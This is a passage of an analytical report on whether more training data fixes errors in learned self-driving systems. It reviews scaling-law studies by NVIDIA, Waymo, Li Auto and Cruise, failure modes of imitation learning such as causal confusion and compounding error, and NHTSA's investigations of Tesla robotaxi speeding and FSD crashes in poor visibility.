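Naumann and colleagues tested this directly by training on ten sets of NVIDIA's recordings, each twice the size of the one before, from 16 hours to 8,192. Each set contained all the smaller ones, and the mix of road types, weather and daylight stayed nearly constant, so the sets differed mainly in size. The test drives came from different places than the training drives, so the network could not score well by memorizing streets. The main series used a single front camera and an image-processing network called ResNet-18, and the whole system had 18.4 million parameters.

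The main measure for each copy was its final displacement error, the distance between where the network placed the car 3 seconds ahead and where the human driver ended up. The average error fell from about 1.6 metres with 16 hours of training data to 0.91 with 8,192 hours. This average understates the error for lane changes and turns, because most of the recordings show a car keeping its lane. With 8,192 hours, the error was 0.88 metres for lane keeping, 1.54 for lane changes and 1.73 for turns.

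Researchers usually try to describe such a curve with a power law:

y = βx^c

Here y is the error and x is the hours of training data. β is a positive number that sets the height of the curve, and c is a negative number that sets how steeply it falls. Each doubling of the data multiplies the error by 2^c, so enough data would bring it as close to zero as anyone liked. Another formula adds an error floor, ε∞:

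y = ε∞ + βx^c

Now only the part above the floor shrinks with each doubling.

Of the four formulas that Naumann and colleagues compared, they chose the one with a simple floor for the overall error. They rescaled the errors so that the largest equalled 1, and the fit gave β = 1.358, c = −0.396 and ε∞ = 0.543. At 8,192 hours, x^c is about 0.0282, so

y = 0.543 + 1.358 × 0.0282 ≈ 0.581

Only 0.038 of the 0.581 error lies above the floor, so unlimited data could reduce the error by about 6.6%. The researchers estimate that a 1% improvement would take about 4,000 more hours of driving, a 3% improvement about 29,000, and a 5% improvement about 273,000, which is 33 times the amount they had. A company that needed a 10% improvement would face a structural limit unless it changed the network or the way it trained it.

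### How firm is the fitted floor?

The floor is an extrapolation, and its value depended heavily on how many training sets the fit included. With only the five smallest sets, up to 256 hours, the best fit was a clean power law with no floor, which implied an error of 0.69 metres at 8,192 hours. Adding the 512-hour result raised the floor to 0.79 metres, and with all ten sets it was about 0.85 metres.

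The forecasts also underestimated the data required. Using results from up to 2,048 hours of training data, Naumann and colleagues predicted that 4,793 hours would bring the error down to a level that actually took 8,192. For turns they predicted 2,789 hours, about a third of the true amount. The forecast for the largest set was too pessimistic only for lane changes. The figure of 273,000 hours may likewise be too low.

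To save computation, the researchers made fewer passes over the larger sets: twenty over the 16-hour set, four over the 4,096-hour set and two over the 8,192-hour set. The last two networks therefore trained on the same total amount of driving, counting repeats. Some of the flattening at the end could be optimisation error, which longer training would remove. If so, the true floor could be lower than the fitted one.

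Scaling laws can extrapolate well when they rest on more evidence. *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026) describes more than 200 training runs of networks that generate driving video. The resulting law predicted, to within 3.6%, the loss of a network eight times larger than any used to fit it. But that prediction extrapolated network size rather than the amount of training data, and generating realistic video is a different task from choosing a path.

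### A larger network on the same recordings

Naumann and colleagues suspected that their network was too small to use all the data, so they repeated the series with a larger image network, ResNet-50, which raised the total to 31.5 million parameters. The larger system matched the small one's best error with about 3,000 hours of data, 63% less than the 8,192 hours the small one had needed. It needed about 2,600 hours to do the same for turns and about 1,800 for lane changes.

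The floor was thus a property of the small network and does not show that learning from recordings had reached its limit. The evidence is incomplete, though, because matching an error of 0.91 metres does not show that the larger network can get below 0.85, and the researchers give no fitted floor for it. They do show that its error was falling faster than the small network's when data was plentiful.

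A formula from Waymo explains why changing the network's size is such a useful test. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, write the loss of a network with d parameters and n training examples as

L(d, n) = E + A/d^a + B/n^b

where E, A, B, a and b are numbers fitted to the results. The term with n corresponds to estimation error and the term with d to approximation error. If engineers keep the network fixed and add data, the curve flattens out at E + A/d^a, which looks like a hard floor until someone tries a larger network.

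A shortage of data can also make larger networks look useless. In *DriveGPT*, a study from the robotaxi company Cruise, Huang, Wolff and colleagues (2025) trained networks of 1.5 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 2.2 million to 120 million examples of human driving. With 21 million examples or fewer, network size hardly mattered. With 42 million, larger networks helped up to 12 million parameters, and with 120 million they helped up to about 94 million.

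Their results also show that the rate of improvement depends on which error is measured. The fitted law describes the loss on driving examples held back from training. Its exponent is −0.102, so doubling the data cuts that loss by only about 7%. Huang and colleagues estimate that cutting it by a further 10% would take 350 million more examples, almost three times their full set. Collisions fell much faster. When the training data for a 26-million-parameter network grew from 2.2 million to 120 million examples, the share of planned paths that ran into another road user fell by 80%, while the law implies a fall of about a third in the loss. Most of the reduction in collisions came by 21 million examples, when the rate was already down 73%.

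The two measures also levelled off at different network sizes. The loss stopped improving noticeably beyond 94 million parameters, but a network of 163 million had 8% fewer collisions. These are open-loop figures. Cruise also let a small version of the network drive a real car in city traffic, but the researchers give only examples of this driving and no failure rate.

### When the network has to drive

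Naumann and colleagues also ran their networks in DRIVE Sim, NVIDIA's simulator, on two motorway scenarios with very little traffic. The car mainly had to stay in its lane, and the researchers measured how far it drove on average before it left the drivable area. That distance grew until the training set reached 256 hours and then levelled off at about 1 kilometre, although the open-loop error continued to fall with every larger set. They tried planning layers up to four times as wide and altered the training images to narrow the gap between real video and computer graphics, but neither change helped. They attributed the plateau partly to the way an imitating car drifts into positions missing from its training recordings.

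A larger study found a milder version of the same problem. For *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024) collected 4 million demonstrations, about 30,000 hours, with the Chinese carmaker Li Auto. Open-loop error followed a power law with an exponent of −0.188 and no floor, so each doubling of the data cut the error by about 12%.

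For the closed-loop test, Zheng and colleagues rebuilt 100 recorded scenes as three-dimensional models, let the network drive through them and scored it on five qualities. Navigation and efficiency improved steadily as the data grew, while compliance with traffic rules improved unevenly. Safety and comfort rose quickly at first and kept improving, but their gains slowed somewhere between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations. Zheng and colleagues warn that the closed-loop scenes did not match the open-loop ones, which weakens any comparison between the two sets of results.

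The Waymo study suggests the opposite. Baniodeh and colleagues used about 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers to train 84 networks of 0.9 million to 118 million parameters. For each of seven fixed amounts of computation, they looked for the best balance between network size and training data. With ten times the computation, the best network was about four times larger and trained on nearly three times as many examples.

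They then adapted networks of increasing size to follow a route and let them drive in 30-second simulated scenarios. A scenario counted as failed if the car collided or made much more or much less progress than the human driver. Failures fell as computation grew, and a power law with a constant fitted the decline.

Waymo publicly claims more than the experiment supports. Its *New Insights for Scaling Laws in Autonomous Driving* presents the closed-loop result as the first sign that more data and computation can improve driving in the real world, and adds that developers can begin to know this "with certainty". Baniodeh and colleagues are more careful. They ran all their closed-loop tests in simulation, and they write that their range of computation was too narrow to establish a power law for driving performance. They also can't say what the constant in their fits represents. It could reflect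 unpredictability in human driving, but they suspect it comes from the size of the dataset, the heavy overlap between training examples and the limited description of each scene given to the network.

### Why the closed-loop results differ

The three experiments differ in almost every respect that could affect the outcome.

| | NVIDIA | Li Auto | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most training data | 8,192 hours | About 30,000 hours | About 447,000 hours |
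| Network size | Two image networks, several planner widths | Fixed | Grew together with the data |
| Input | Camera images of the present moment | Camera images and lidar, with 2 seconds of history | Lane geometry, traffic-light states and tracked road users, with 5 seconds of history |
| Choice of path | A single predicted path | The highest-scoring of several predicted paths | One of 128 sampled paths, chosen for closeness to the others and for progress |
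| Simulated test | Two quiet motorway scenarios | 100 rebuilt scenes | Recorded scenarios with replayed and simulated road users |
| Closed-loop result | Flat after 256 hours | Safety and comfort gains slow | Failures keep falling |

The kind of input probably matters a great deal. Waymo's network received a finished description of the scene instead of camera images, in the same form during training and in simulation, so it could not fail because the graphics looked unfamiliar or because it had missed a traffic light. The result therefore applies to planning with good perception already in place, and only indirectly supports the claim that a network working from raw video, such as Tesla's, will improve in the same way.

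NVIDIA's test has the opposite weakness, because its network learned from real video and then had to drive through computer graphics. The network also had no memory of the previous moment. Its simulated car left a quiet motorway every kilometre, which is so far below the standard of any product on the road that the plateau in its performance may have little bearing on a mature system.

Baniodeh and colleagues attribute the conflict to method: they argue that earlier researchers compared different designs, whereas they kept a simple design and changed only its scale. That does not explain the other two experiments in the table, in which the researchers also kept one basic design and added data. In the Waymo paper, Baniodeh and colleagues also credit Zheng and colleagues with finding a power law in both open-loop and closed-loop tests, but Zheng and colleagues state plainly that their closed-loop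 results did not follow one.

### Changing the planner or the training method

Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues at Mercedes-Benz and the Max Planck Institute for Informatics isolated one of these differences in *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026). They trained two kinds of planner on the same sets of driving data from CARLA, a public simulator. A point estimator outputs one best path, which tends towards the middle when human drivers split between two options. A diffusion planner starts with random noise and refines it step by step into one plausible path, so it can commit to either option.

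Both planners completed more test routes each time the training set roughly doubled. After about 8,000 scenes, the point estimator's gains slowed, much as in the Li Auto study. The diffusion planner did slightly worse with little data but kept improving at a constant rate up to the largest set. Since the recordings, the simulator and the rest of the network were the same, the slowdown must have come from the type of planner. Someone testing only the point estimator could easily have mistaken it for a limit of imitation learning.

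In another experiment on the same system, Holtz and colleagues reduced the spatial detail that reached the planner. With the same training data, the share of routes completed rose from 36% to 57%. The average open-loop error barely changed, from 1.45 to 1.43 metres, so that measure alone would not have revealed the improvement.

Changing the training method can have an even larger effect. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained networks on Waymo's public recordings, leaving out every scene with traffic lights. When a network was trained to copy human drivers, its closed-loop results levelled off after about 20,000 scenes of 9 seconds each. A network trained by reinforcement learning on at most 10,000 scenes had much lower collision rates and covered 99% of the distance to its goals. Jeon and colleagues also read the networks' internal signals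 and found that in near-collisions the networks often registered the dangerous vehicle too late, so the better scores did not mean that the reinforcement-learning network understood traffic well.

The amount of training data at which improvement slows also varies widely. It is about 50 hours of driving in the study by Jeon and colleagues, 256 hours in NVIDIA's, and between 1,500 and 5,300 hours in Li Auto's, if its demonstrations were all of average length. If imitation learning had a fixed limit, these figures should be closer together. They seem to depend more on the network and the test than on imitation learning itself.

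Studies of robots show similarly mixed results. In *KlaskTron-IL* (2026), a robot learned a table-top ball game by imitation. With 60 times as many demonstrations, it predicted the expert's moves much better but played no better against its opponent. In *WorldToken* (2026), by contrast, robots completed more of their tasks as the training data grew. Larger networks copied the demonstrated movements more closely, but their task completion did not improve to match.

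### What a plateau proves

If a system's error stays level through several doublings of the data, and each network trained for long enough, more of the same recordings will probably not help that system. But the plateau doesn't show that a different design would have the same limit. In the experiments above, a larger network, more data, a planner that could commit to one option and reinforcement learning each overcame an apparent limit. NVIDIA's closed-loop plateau persisted through the changes its researchers tried, but they didn't try a different type of planner or training method.

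An error curve that keeps falling doesn't prove a learning shortfall either, because it may fall too slowly to matter. Under the power law that Zheng and colleagues fitted, halving the open-loop error takes 40 times the data. Starting from 30,000 hours, that is 1.2 million hours, nearly three times what Waymo used. Cutting the error to a tenth would take about 6 billion hours. The power law has no minimum error, but a company that needed such a cut would still face a structural limit because it could never gather that much data.

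The feasible amount of training data depends on more than the size of a company's fleet. Baniodeh and colleagues found that a network also learns from other vehicles that its car observes, with ten observed miles worth two or three miles of the car's own driving. All their observations came from Waymo's cars, so recordings from elsewhere might be worth less. Choosing the data well also helps. In *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026) fitted a separate scaling law to each category of driving and added data where they predicted the largest gain. Their method scored higher on obeying driving rules than other selection methods, with up to 80% less data.

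These results are hard to apply to an error like the one in Austin, mainly because the curves show averages. None of them plots wrong-lane entries or red-light violations per junction against the amount of training data. Holtz and colleagues come closest, because they examined the remaining failures of their best system, which completed 73% of its routes. It ran a red light in 19% of the failed attempts, or about 5% of all attempts. It also sometimes ignored an instruction to change lanes and left a multilane road at the wrong exit. They attribute the missed lane changes to a navigation signal too weak to prompt the car in time, so they propose a stronger signal rather than more driving data.

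## When does more data leave an error in place or make it worse?

Besides local problems such as a weak navigation signal, imitation learning has general weaknesses that more recordings may not fix. A network that copies drivers can learn the wrong cue, drift into positions missing from the recordings, or pick up habits its maker does not want. In one well-known experiment, training on ten times as much data made the driving worse.

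### Learning from the wrong cue

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates causal confusion with two hypothetical networks that learn to brake from the same recordings. Network A's input shows the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Network B gets the same images with the dashboard covered. Both match the recorded drivers closely. On the road, B brakes for pedestrians, but A brakes only when the light is on, and the light comes on only after braking has begun.

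The wrong rule fits the recordings well because braking lasts a while. Suppose a driver brakes for three seconds and the camera takes ten images a second. The light is off in the first image and on in the other 29, so "brake when the light is on" is right for 29 of the 30 images. That proportion is the same in a thousand such recordings as in ten. A rule based on the pedestrian would be right for all 30, but switching to it would reduce the training error only slightly.

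Open-loop tests also fail to reveal the problem, because the brake light still coincides with braking in new recordings of human drivers. This correlation fails only when the network drives, because its own actions then determine whether the light is on.

De Haan and colleagues tested this on simple control tasks and video games, including Pong. They trained identical networks on the same demonstrations but showed some of them the expert's previous action, which in the games appeared as a number in the corner of the screen. All the networks predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly. The networks that didn't see the previous action approached the expert's performance as the demonstrations increased, while those that did either needed many more demonstrations to do as well or never caught up. In Pong, the network that saw the previous action predicted the expert's actions better but played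 worse.

Causal confusion can therefore produce a learning shortfall in one task and a structural limit in another. For driving, de Haan and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A network that received the car's recent path predicted the demonstrations better than one that did not, but it drove worse. It needed 2.9 interventions on average, compared with 1.3 for the other network, and had 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4. Both counts varied widely, so the sizes of these gaps are uncertain.

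A real car needs the history to keep track of a cyclist who has just passed behind a van, so removing it is not an attractive fix. Tesla gives its network half a minute of video, which provides that memory but also gives the network many chances to learn from its own past actions.

### The car that would not set off

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, found a case of causal confusion that grew with the data. In CARLA, a public driving simulator, they collected 100 hours of demonstrations from an automated driver with perfect knowledge of the town. Their network received one camera image, the car's speed and a navigation command. They trained copies of it on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of demonstrations, then tested each copy in the training town and in a new one.

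Ten hours gave the best results in most conditions, though not in all of them.

| Test | 10 hours | 100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Trips completed, new town and weather, empty roads | 91% | 55% |
| Trips that ran out of time, new town and weather, empty roads | 4% | 42% |
| Trips completed, new town and weather, regular traffic | 57% | 43% |
| Trips completed, training town, regular traffic | 83% | 87% |
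| Red lights crossed, training town | 47% | 27% |
| Red lights crossed, new town and weather | 64% | 78% |

The extra data made the car much better at stopping for red lights in the town where it had trained but worse at it elsewhere. Judging progress only on familiar streets would be especially misleading for red lights, because it would miss the decline.

Many of the failed trips ended with the car standing still, and the share of trips that failed this way rose with the amount of training data. Codevilla and colleagues call this the inertia problem, and they counted a case whenever the car did not try to accelerate for at least 8 seconds before time ran out. The simulator saved ten examples per second, so a 30-second wait at a red light produces 300 examples, and in 299 of them the right action is to stay put. A network can do well on these examples by learning that a stopped car stays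 stopped, without learning to look for the green light.

All the demonstrations came from a single town with 2.9 kilometres of road. Even at an average of 17.5 kilometres per hour, half the automated driver's cruising speed, 100 hours of driving would cover that distance about 600 times. Codevilla and colleagues blame this lack of variety, because the data gained examples of common behaviour faster than it gained new situations. A fleet that records in thousands of towns does not have the same problem, although its recordings also contain a lot of waiting at red lights.

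The result also depended on starting from a network already trained on ordinary photographs. When the researchers trained a network from scratch, 100 hours of data gave the highest success rates, but these were still lower than the photograph-trained network achieved with less data, and stopped-car failures still increased. In dense traffic, success in the new town and weather fell from 25% to 13%, but success rates varied by more than that between networks trained on the same data. The drop on empty roads was too large for such variation to explain.

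Codevilla and colleagues partly fixed the problem by also training the network to estimate the car's speed, which forced it to use visual signs of how fast the car should be going. With 10 hours of data, this change raised the share of completed trips on empty roads in the new town and weather from 66% to 90%. The figures above already include it.

In *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving*, Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2021) built a system that summarised the scene as 128 quantities, tested which of them helped to predict the driver's later speed, and discarded all but two. They report that this cut stopped-car failures by more than 75% and collisions by more than 30% compared with earlier systems in CARLA. The system still learned from recordings of an automated driver in one town, so changing the network may be enough to reduce the inertia problem. But the test identifies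 true causes only if the 128 quantities include everything that influences the driver, a condition that is hard to meet on a real street.

It is less clear whether large recent systems still get worse with more data. In the scaling experiments of 2024 to 2026, closed-loop driving improved or levelled off, with no reported decline like the one in CARLA. Waymo's test is the best evidence because it counted too little progress as a failure, and failures still fell. But Waymo's system chose among its candidate paths partly by how far they would take the car, which could mask a tendency to stay stopped. None of these experiments tracked stopped-car failures separately as the data grew. The effect has evidently not dominated in large systems, but it could persist in some situations.

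### Small mistakes that carry the car away

A network can rely on the right cues and still fail. One small mistake can move the car into a position that is rare in the recordings, where another mistake is more likely. Researchers call this compounding error.

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out how bad it can get in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). Suppose a trip consists of T decisions, and the network gets each one wrong with probability ε as long as it stays in situations that the recordings cover. In the worst case, the first mistake takes it out of those situations for good, and every later decision is wrong as well. A first mistake at step t then spoils T − t + 1 decisions. Since the chance that the first mistake falls on any given step is at most ε, the expected number of wrong decisions is at most

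ε × [T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = εT(T + 1)/2

The expected number of wrong decisions grows in proportion to T²ε. If the car returned to familiar situations after every wrong decision, the expected number would be only Tε.

For example, suppose a car makes ten decisions a second, or 600 a minute, and ε is 0.0001, or one mistake in 10,000 decisions. If the car recovers at once, it makes 0.06 wrong decisions a minute, or one about every 17 minutes. In the worst case, a single mistake makes every later decision in that minute wrong, and the car makes 18 wrong decisions a minute on average. The chance of at least one mistake during the minute is about 6% in both cases.

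More recordings lower ε but do not teach the car to recover. To lower the worst case from 18 to 0.06, ε would have to fall by a factor of 300. At the rates Bottou and Bousquet cite for estimation error, that would take 300 to 90,000 times as much data.

The formula gives an upper limit on the error, and real cars usually do much better. A car that has drifted by ten centimetres still has a fairly normal view of the road, and human drivers correct small drifts all the time, so the recordings contain some recoveries. In Austin, Maurer's car reached the opposing lane, where few recorded drivers would have been, and still steered back. Developers can also create recoveries on purpose. Codevilla and colleagues occasionally nudged the automated driver's steering and trained the network only on the corrections that followed.

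Compounding error can help to explain a closed-loop plateau like NVIDIA's, but not why driving would get worse with more data.

### Copying what the drivers do wrong

Imitation also fails when the recorded drivers do something that the company does not want. Suppose the limit in an active school zone is 20 miles per hour, and that 40% of recorded drivers pass at 20, 35% at 26 and 25% at 30. (These figures are invented.) The result depends on how training scores the network:

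- Squared error leads the network to the average speed, 24.6.
- Absolute error, which Codevilla and colleagues used for their controls, leads it to the median, 26.
- A network that learns the whole range of behaviour and picks one plausible speed each time will break the limit on 60% of its trips.

More recordings of the same drivers only make these results more precise. If the company keeps only the recordings of drivers who obeyed the limit, the same network with the same scoring will learn to drive at 20. The speeding is therefore a learning shortfall by the definition used here, because more relevant data fixes it, even though no amount of unfiltered data would.

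The scoring can also give too little weight to the moments that matter. If a half-hour trip includes 20 seconds in a school zone, they make up about 1% of the examples. Unless the developers weight them more heavily, the penalty for driving a metre too far is the same in a school zone as on an empty road.

### Corrections from an expert

Ross and Bagnell, with Geoffrey Gordon, proposed a remedy for compounding error in 2011. They called it DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, and it collects examples from the positions that the network itself gets into:

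1. Train the network on recorded driving.
2. Let it drive, and save the situations it reaches.
3. Have an expert give the right action for each of them.
4. Add these answers to the training data, retrain the network and repeat.

The number of wrong decisions then grows in proportion to Tε if two conditions hold. The network must be able to match the expert in the situations its own driving creates, since ε now measures its mistakes there. The expert must be able to recover from any single mistake with limited harm, which is impossible if the mistake puts the car in front of a lorry.

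Corrections also help with causal confusion. If network A approaches a pedestrian with the brake light off, the expert says to brake, and that example separates the pedestrian from the light as a reason for braking. De Haan and colleagues collected such answers with far fewer questions than DAgger. They trained one network that could act on any combination of possible cues, and asked the expert only about situations where versions using different cues disagreed most. When no expert was available, they let the versions act and compared the results.

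Copied habits are harder to remove this way. If the expert speeds in school zones, the corrections will teach speeding too.

### Rewards and self-play

Reinforcement learning can remove a bad habit because it scores a network on the results of its driving instead of on how closely it matches a human driver. Waymo has combined it with imitation learning. According to Understanding AI, Anguelov co-authored a 2022 study in which networks trained by both methods tended to drive better than those trained by imitation alone. The imitation-only networks drove well in common situations but made mistakes in unusual or dangerous ones, which were rare in the data.

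Anguelov works for Tesla's main competitor, and his remarks play down Tesla's biggest advantage, the recordings it can gather from customers' cars. Lee makes the same argument more directly, saying that reinforcement learning needs scored attempts, so a huge collection of recorded human driving may not help it much. But recordings can still supply realistic situations to practise in.

*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) used 335,000 recorded 20-second scenes as starting points from which simulated cars drove on. A small network, the teacher, first learned by reinforcement learning in self-play, meaning that copies of itself controlled the surrounding cars. The teacher received exact positions instead of images, which reduced the computation enough to make 25 billion training steps practical.

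A larger network, the student, then learned to drive from simple computer graphics. The student also controlled every car, and at each position the teacher supplied the path it would have taken itself, as the expert does in DAgger. Finally, the researchers adapted the student's image processing to real camera images and left its planner unchanged.

In this simulator, plain imitation stopped improving after about 100 million steps, while self-play with corrections kept improving. A further test compared the training methods in HUGSIM, a simulator built from real street scenes, using the same network design throughout. The network trained by plain imitation scored 18.6, the one trained with ordinary DAgger 30.1, and the self-play version 33.2. Correcting the network in positions it reached by its own driving accounted for 11.5 of the 14.6 points gained, and letting it control all the cars accounted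 for the other 3.1.

These networks were still far from ready for the road, as even the best self-play version completed only about half of each route on average. It also did worse than a network trained on human driving in the hardest scenes, where other cars tried to cause collisions, scoring 21.6 against 32.5. Rowe and colleagues found that the network trained on human driving tended to drive fast enough to escape, while the self-play network gave way and often got stuck. Across all the tests, though, the self-play network hit things at a lower average speed, 2 metres per second against 5.3.

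Practice in simulation also can't teach a network about things the simulator leaves out. This simulator had no debris, unusual obstacles or weather. Similarly, a reward that penalises collisions and leaving the road but ignores speed limits doesn't train the network to obey them.

Rowe and colleagues regard the weaknesses of imitation as intrinsic and say that more data alone will not remove them. Their experiments support this for compounding error, because ordinary imitation levelled off and the same design improved once it received corrections. Compounding error is therefore a limit of imitation from passive recordings, and it does not show that a learned system cannot drive. The same is true of a habit that nearly all the recorded drivers share. Causal confusion is less of a barrier, since Samsami and colleagues greatly reduced the stopped-car problem without any corrections.

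More driving data may therefore fail to fix an error even when the car doesn't need new sensors or hand-written rules. The argument also has to match how the system is trained. Tesla's training now includes reinforcement learning, so a proof about pure imitation doesn't settle what its current software can learn.

### Speeding in school zones

A recent petition about Tesla's robotaxis shows how hard it is to identify these mechanisms from outside the company. The petition, which NHTSA received on September 23, 2026, alleges that the cars exceed posted speed limits in active school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) estimates that it covers 1,000 Model Y and Cybercab vehicles. The resume lists no crashes and four incidents, three of them social media reports included in the petition, but does not give a cause for the alleged speeding.

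NHTSA has until about January 21, 2027 to grant or deny the petition, according to *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026). Until then there is no formal defect investigation, and the open file does not mean that Tesla broke any rule, according to *Tesla enfrenta nuevas dudas por sus robotaxis en zonas escolares* (La Opinión, 2026).

If the allegation is true, each possible cause predicts a different pattern of speeding.

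| Possible cause | When the car would speed | What should stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal confusion | When a usual companion of the lower limit is missing, such as a slow car ahead | Examples or corrections that separate the cue from the limit |
| Compounding error | After an unusual approach, such as entering the zone much too fast | Practice in recovering from such approaches |
| Copied habit | Steadily, by about as much as local drivers do | Recordings of drivers who obey, or a penalty for speeding |
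| Too few examples | Mostly in kinds of school zone that are rare in the data | More recordings of those zones |
| Ordinary fault in a map or setting | At particular schools or hours, or by the same margin everywhere | A corrected map or setting |

Compounding error seems the least likely explanation, because a car going slightly too fast only has to slow down, and the recordings contain many examples of that. A speed setting is more plausible. Tesla offers owners a profile called "Mad Max" that ignores speed limits, according to Infobae's *Estados Unidos investiga si los robotaxis de Tesla superan el límite de* (2026). A robotaxi has no driver to choose such a profile, so Tesla itself would have chosen any margin above the limit.

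The car may also be working from the wrong speed limit. A Belgian safety group found that Tesla's supervised system often misreads speed limits, according to a headline linked from Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026). The cameras, the map or too little training on certain signs could cause these errors.

Three videos are too few to distinguish these patterns, especially since the petitioner submitted them to show speeding. But Lambert also mentions speeding in videos from the Austin launch, and that fits a copied habit or a general speed setting slightly better than a problem specific to school zones.

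## Could any software have avoided the error with this car's sensors and computer?

A car may misread a speed sign because its software was trained on too few such signs, or because glare hid the number from the camera. In the second case, no amount of training would help. Whether any software could have avoided an error depends on whether the car's sensors recorded enough to show what it should do, and whether its computer could have worked that out in time.

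### Scenes that leave the same record

The information test is whether two road scenes that require different actions leave exactly the same record in the car's sensors. If they do, no training can make the software act correctly in both. The record has to include everything the car can use, such as earlier video frames, its speed and its map, because an image that is ambiguous alone may be clear in context.

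Real scenes seldom leave identical records. More often, a record makes some scenes likelier than others, and the least possible error takes those probabilities into account:

R* = average over x of [ min over a of Σ_s P(s | x) · L(a, s) ]

Here x is the sensor record, s is a scene that could have produced it, and P(s | x) is the probability of that scene given the record. L(a, s) is the loss from taking action a in scene s. The formula finds the lowest expected loss that any action can achieve for each record, then averages these values over all the records the car will meet. This average is the unavoidable term, E(f*), in the breakdown of error based on Bottou and Bousquet.

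Suppose low sun washes out the camera image so badly that it looks the same with or without an obstacle ahead, and that an obstacle is present in one of every 10,000 such images. A car that always brakes makes 9,999 needless stops for each collision it avoids, while a car that never brakes hits the obstacle. Braking at random half the time halves both the needless stops and the collisions avoided, so the ratio between them stays the same.

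Always braking is better only if a hit does more than 9,999 times as much harm as a needless stop. Hard stops also cause crashes. If one hard stop in 5,000 led to a rear-end collision, a car that always braked would cause about two collisions for each one it prevented.

### Ways around a washed-out image

Earlier frames may show an obstacle that glare hides in the current one. Suppose that in 90% of cases the obstacle was visible before the glare set in. Software that keeps a record of the obstacle can brake in those cases and drive on in the rest.

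Memory also helps when a single image is ambiguous in good light. Leaf Jiang, who runs a company that develops paired-camera systems, said in IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving* that software which infers distance from visual cues can confuse an adult at 50 metres with a child at 25. A 1.8-metre adult and a 0.9-metre child look equally tall at those distances. But if both stand still while the car drives 15 metres closer, the child's image becomes 2.5 times as tall and the adult's only 1.4 times.

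Adding another sensor can help even more if it rarely gives false alarms. The table extends the invented example to a million washed-out images, 100 of which have an obstacle ahead. Both radars detect 99 of the 100 obstacles. The good one gives a false alarm in one of every 1,000 clear scenes, and the poor one in one of every ten.

| What the car does | Hits | Needless stops |
|---|---|---|
| Never brakes | 100 | 0 |
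| Always brakes | 0 | 999,900 |
| Brakes if earlier frames showed an obstacle | 10 | 0 |
| Brakes when the good radar reports an obstacle | 1 | About 1,000 |
| Brakes when the poor radar reports an obstacle | 1 | About 100,000 |

Driving more slowly helps when visibility is poor but not zero. Suppose the cameras can make out a stopped car 40 metres away in dust, the system takes half a second to react, and the brakes slow the car by 7 metres per second each second. At 67 miles per hour the car needs 79 metres to stop, so it hits the stopped car. At 45 miles per hour it needs 39 metres and stops just in time.

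The software can also stop driving, by handing control to a supervisor or pulling over. To do this, it only has to detect that the image is too poor to show whether an obstacle is ahead. That is usually much easier than detecting the obstacle, because a washed-out image looks very different from a clear one. Even if no software could detect a particular car through the glare, software could still avoid hitting it by slowing down or warning the driver early enough.

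### Crashes in glare, fog and dust

NHTSA has been investigating this kind of failure in Tesla's FSD since October 17, 2024. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) describes the four crashes that prompted the investigation, in which cars using FSD had entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One crash killed a pedestrian and another reportedly injured someone. At first NHTSA described the problem broadly, as a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility.

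NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis on March 18, 2026. By then it had identified nine crashes and narrowed the alleged defect to FSD's degradation detection system, which is supposed to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver. Tesla introduced this system when it began dropping radar in mid-2021. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, and NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

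NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Losing track of a vehicle is stronger evidence against a sensor limit than never detecting it. If FSD had been tracking the vehicle, earlier frames must have shown it, so software with a better memory could have slowed the car when the other vehicle disappeared from view. If FSD never detected the vehicle, the cameras may have recorded nothing useful, or the network may have missed what they recorded. NHTSA's summary does not give the number of crashes of each kind.

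The missing warnings point more towards software, because glare and thick dust usually leave visible signs in an image. But the signs may be subtle. Fog can look like a pale, empty stretch of road, and visibility can fade so gradually that no single frame looks wrong.

Tesla began developing an update to the detection system on June 28, 2024, the day after it filed its report on the fatal crash of November 2023. Its own analysis found that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes had the cars been running it, though it would not necessarily have prevented them. The analysis found that the update would not have affected the other six. NHTSA is concerned about both the original and the updated system. It also believes Tesla may have under-reported such crashes, because the company described limitations in its data and labelling that kept it from identifying them consistently.

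In April 2025 Tesla also told investors that a technique called direct photon counting eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. Judging by the name, the network receives the camera's raw light measurements instead of a processed picture. If normal processing discards useful detail, this could help without new hardware, and the information test should then use the raw measurements. But software can't recover detail where the light is so strong that the camera's reading hits its maximum.

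### What NHTSA has asked Tesla for

On July 2, 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), with answers due by August 12. Answers to several of them would help separate a sensor limit from a learning shortfall. NHTSA asked how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. It also asked for video from each crash and for Tesla's assessment of whether photon counting would have improved detection.

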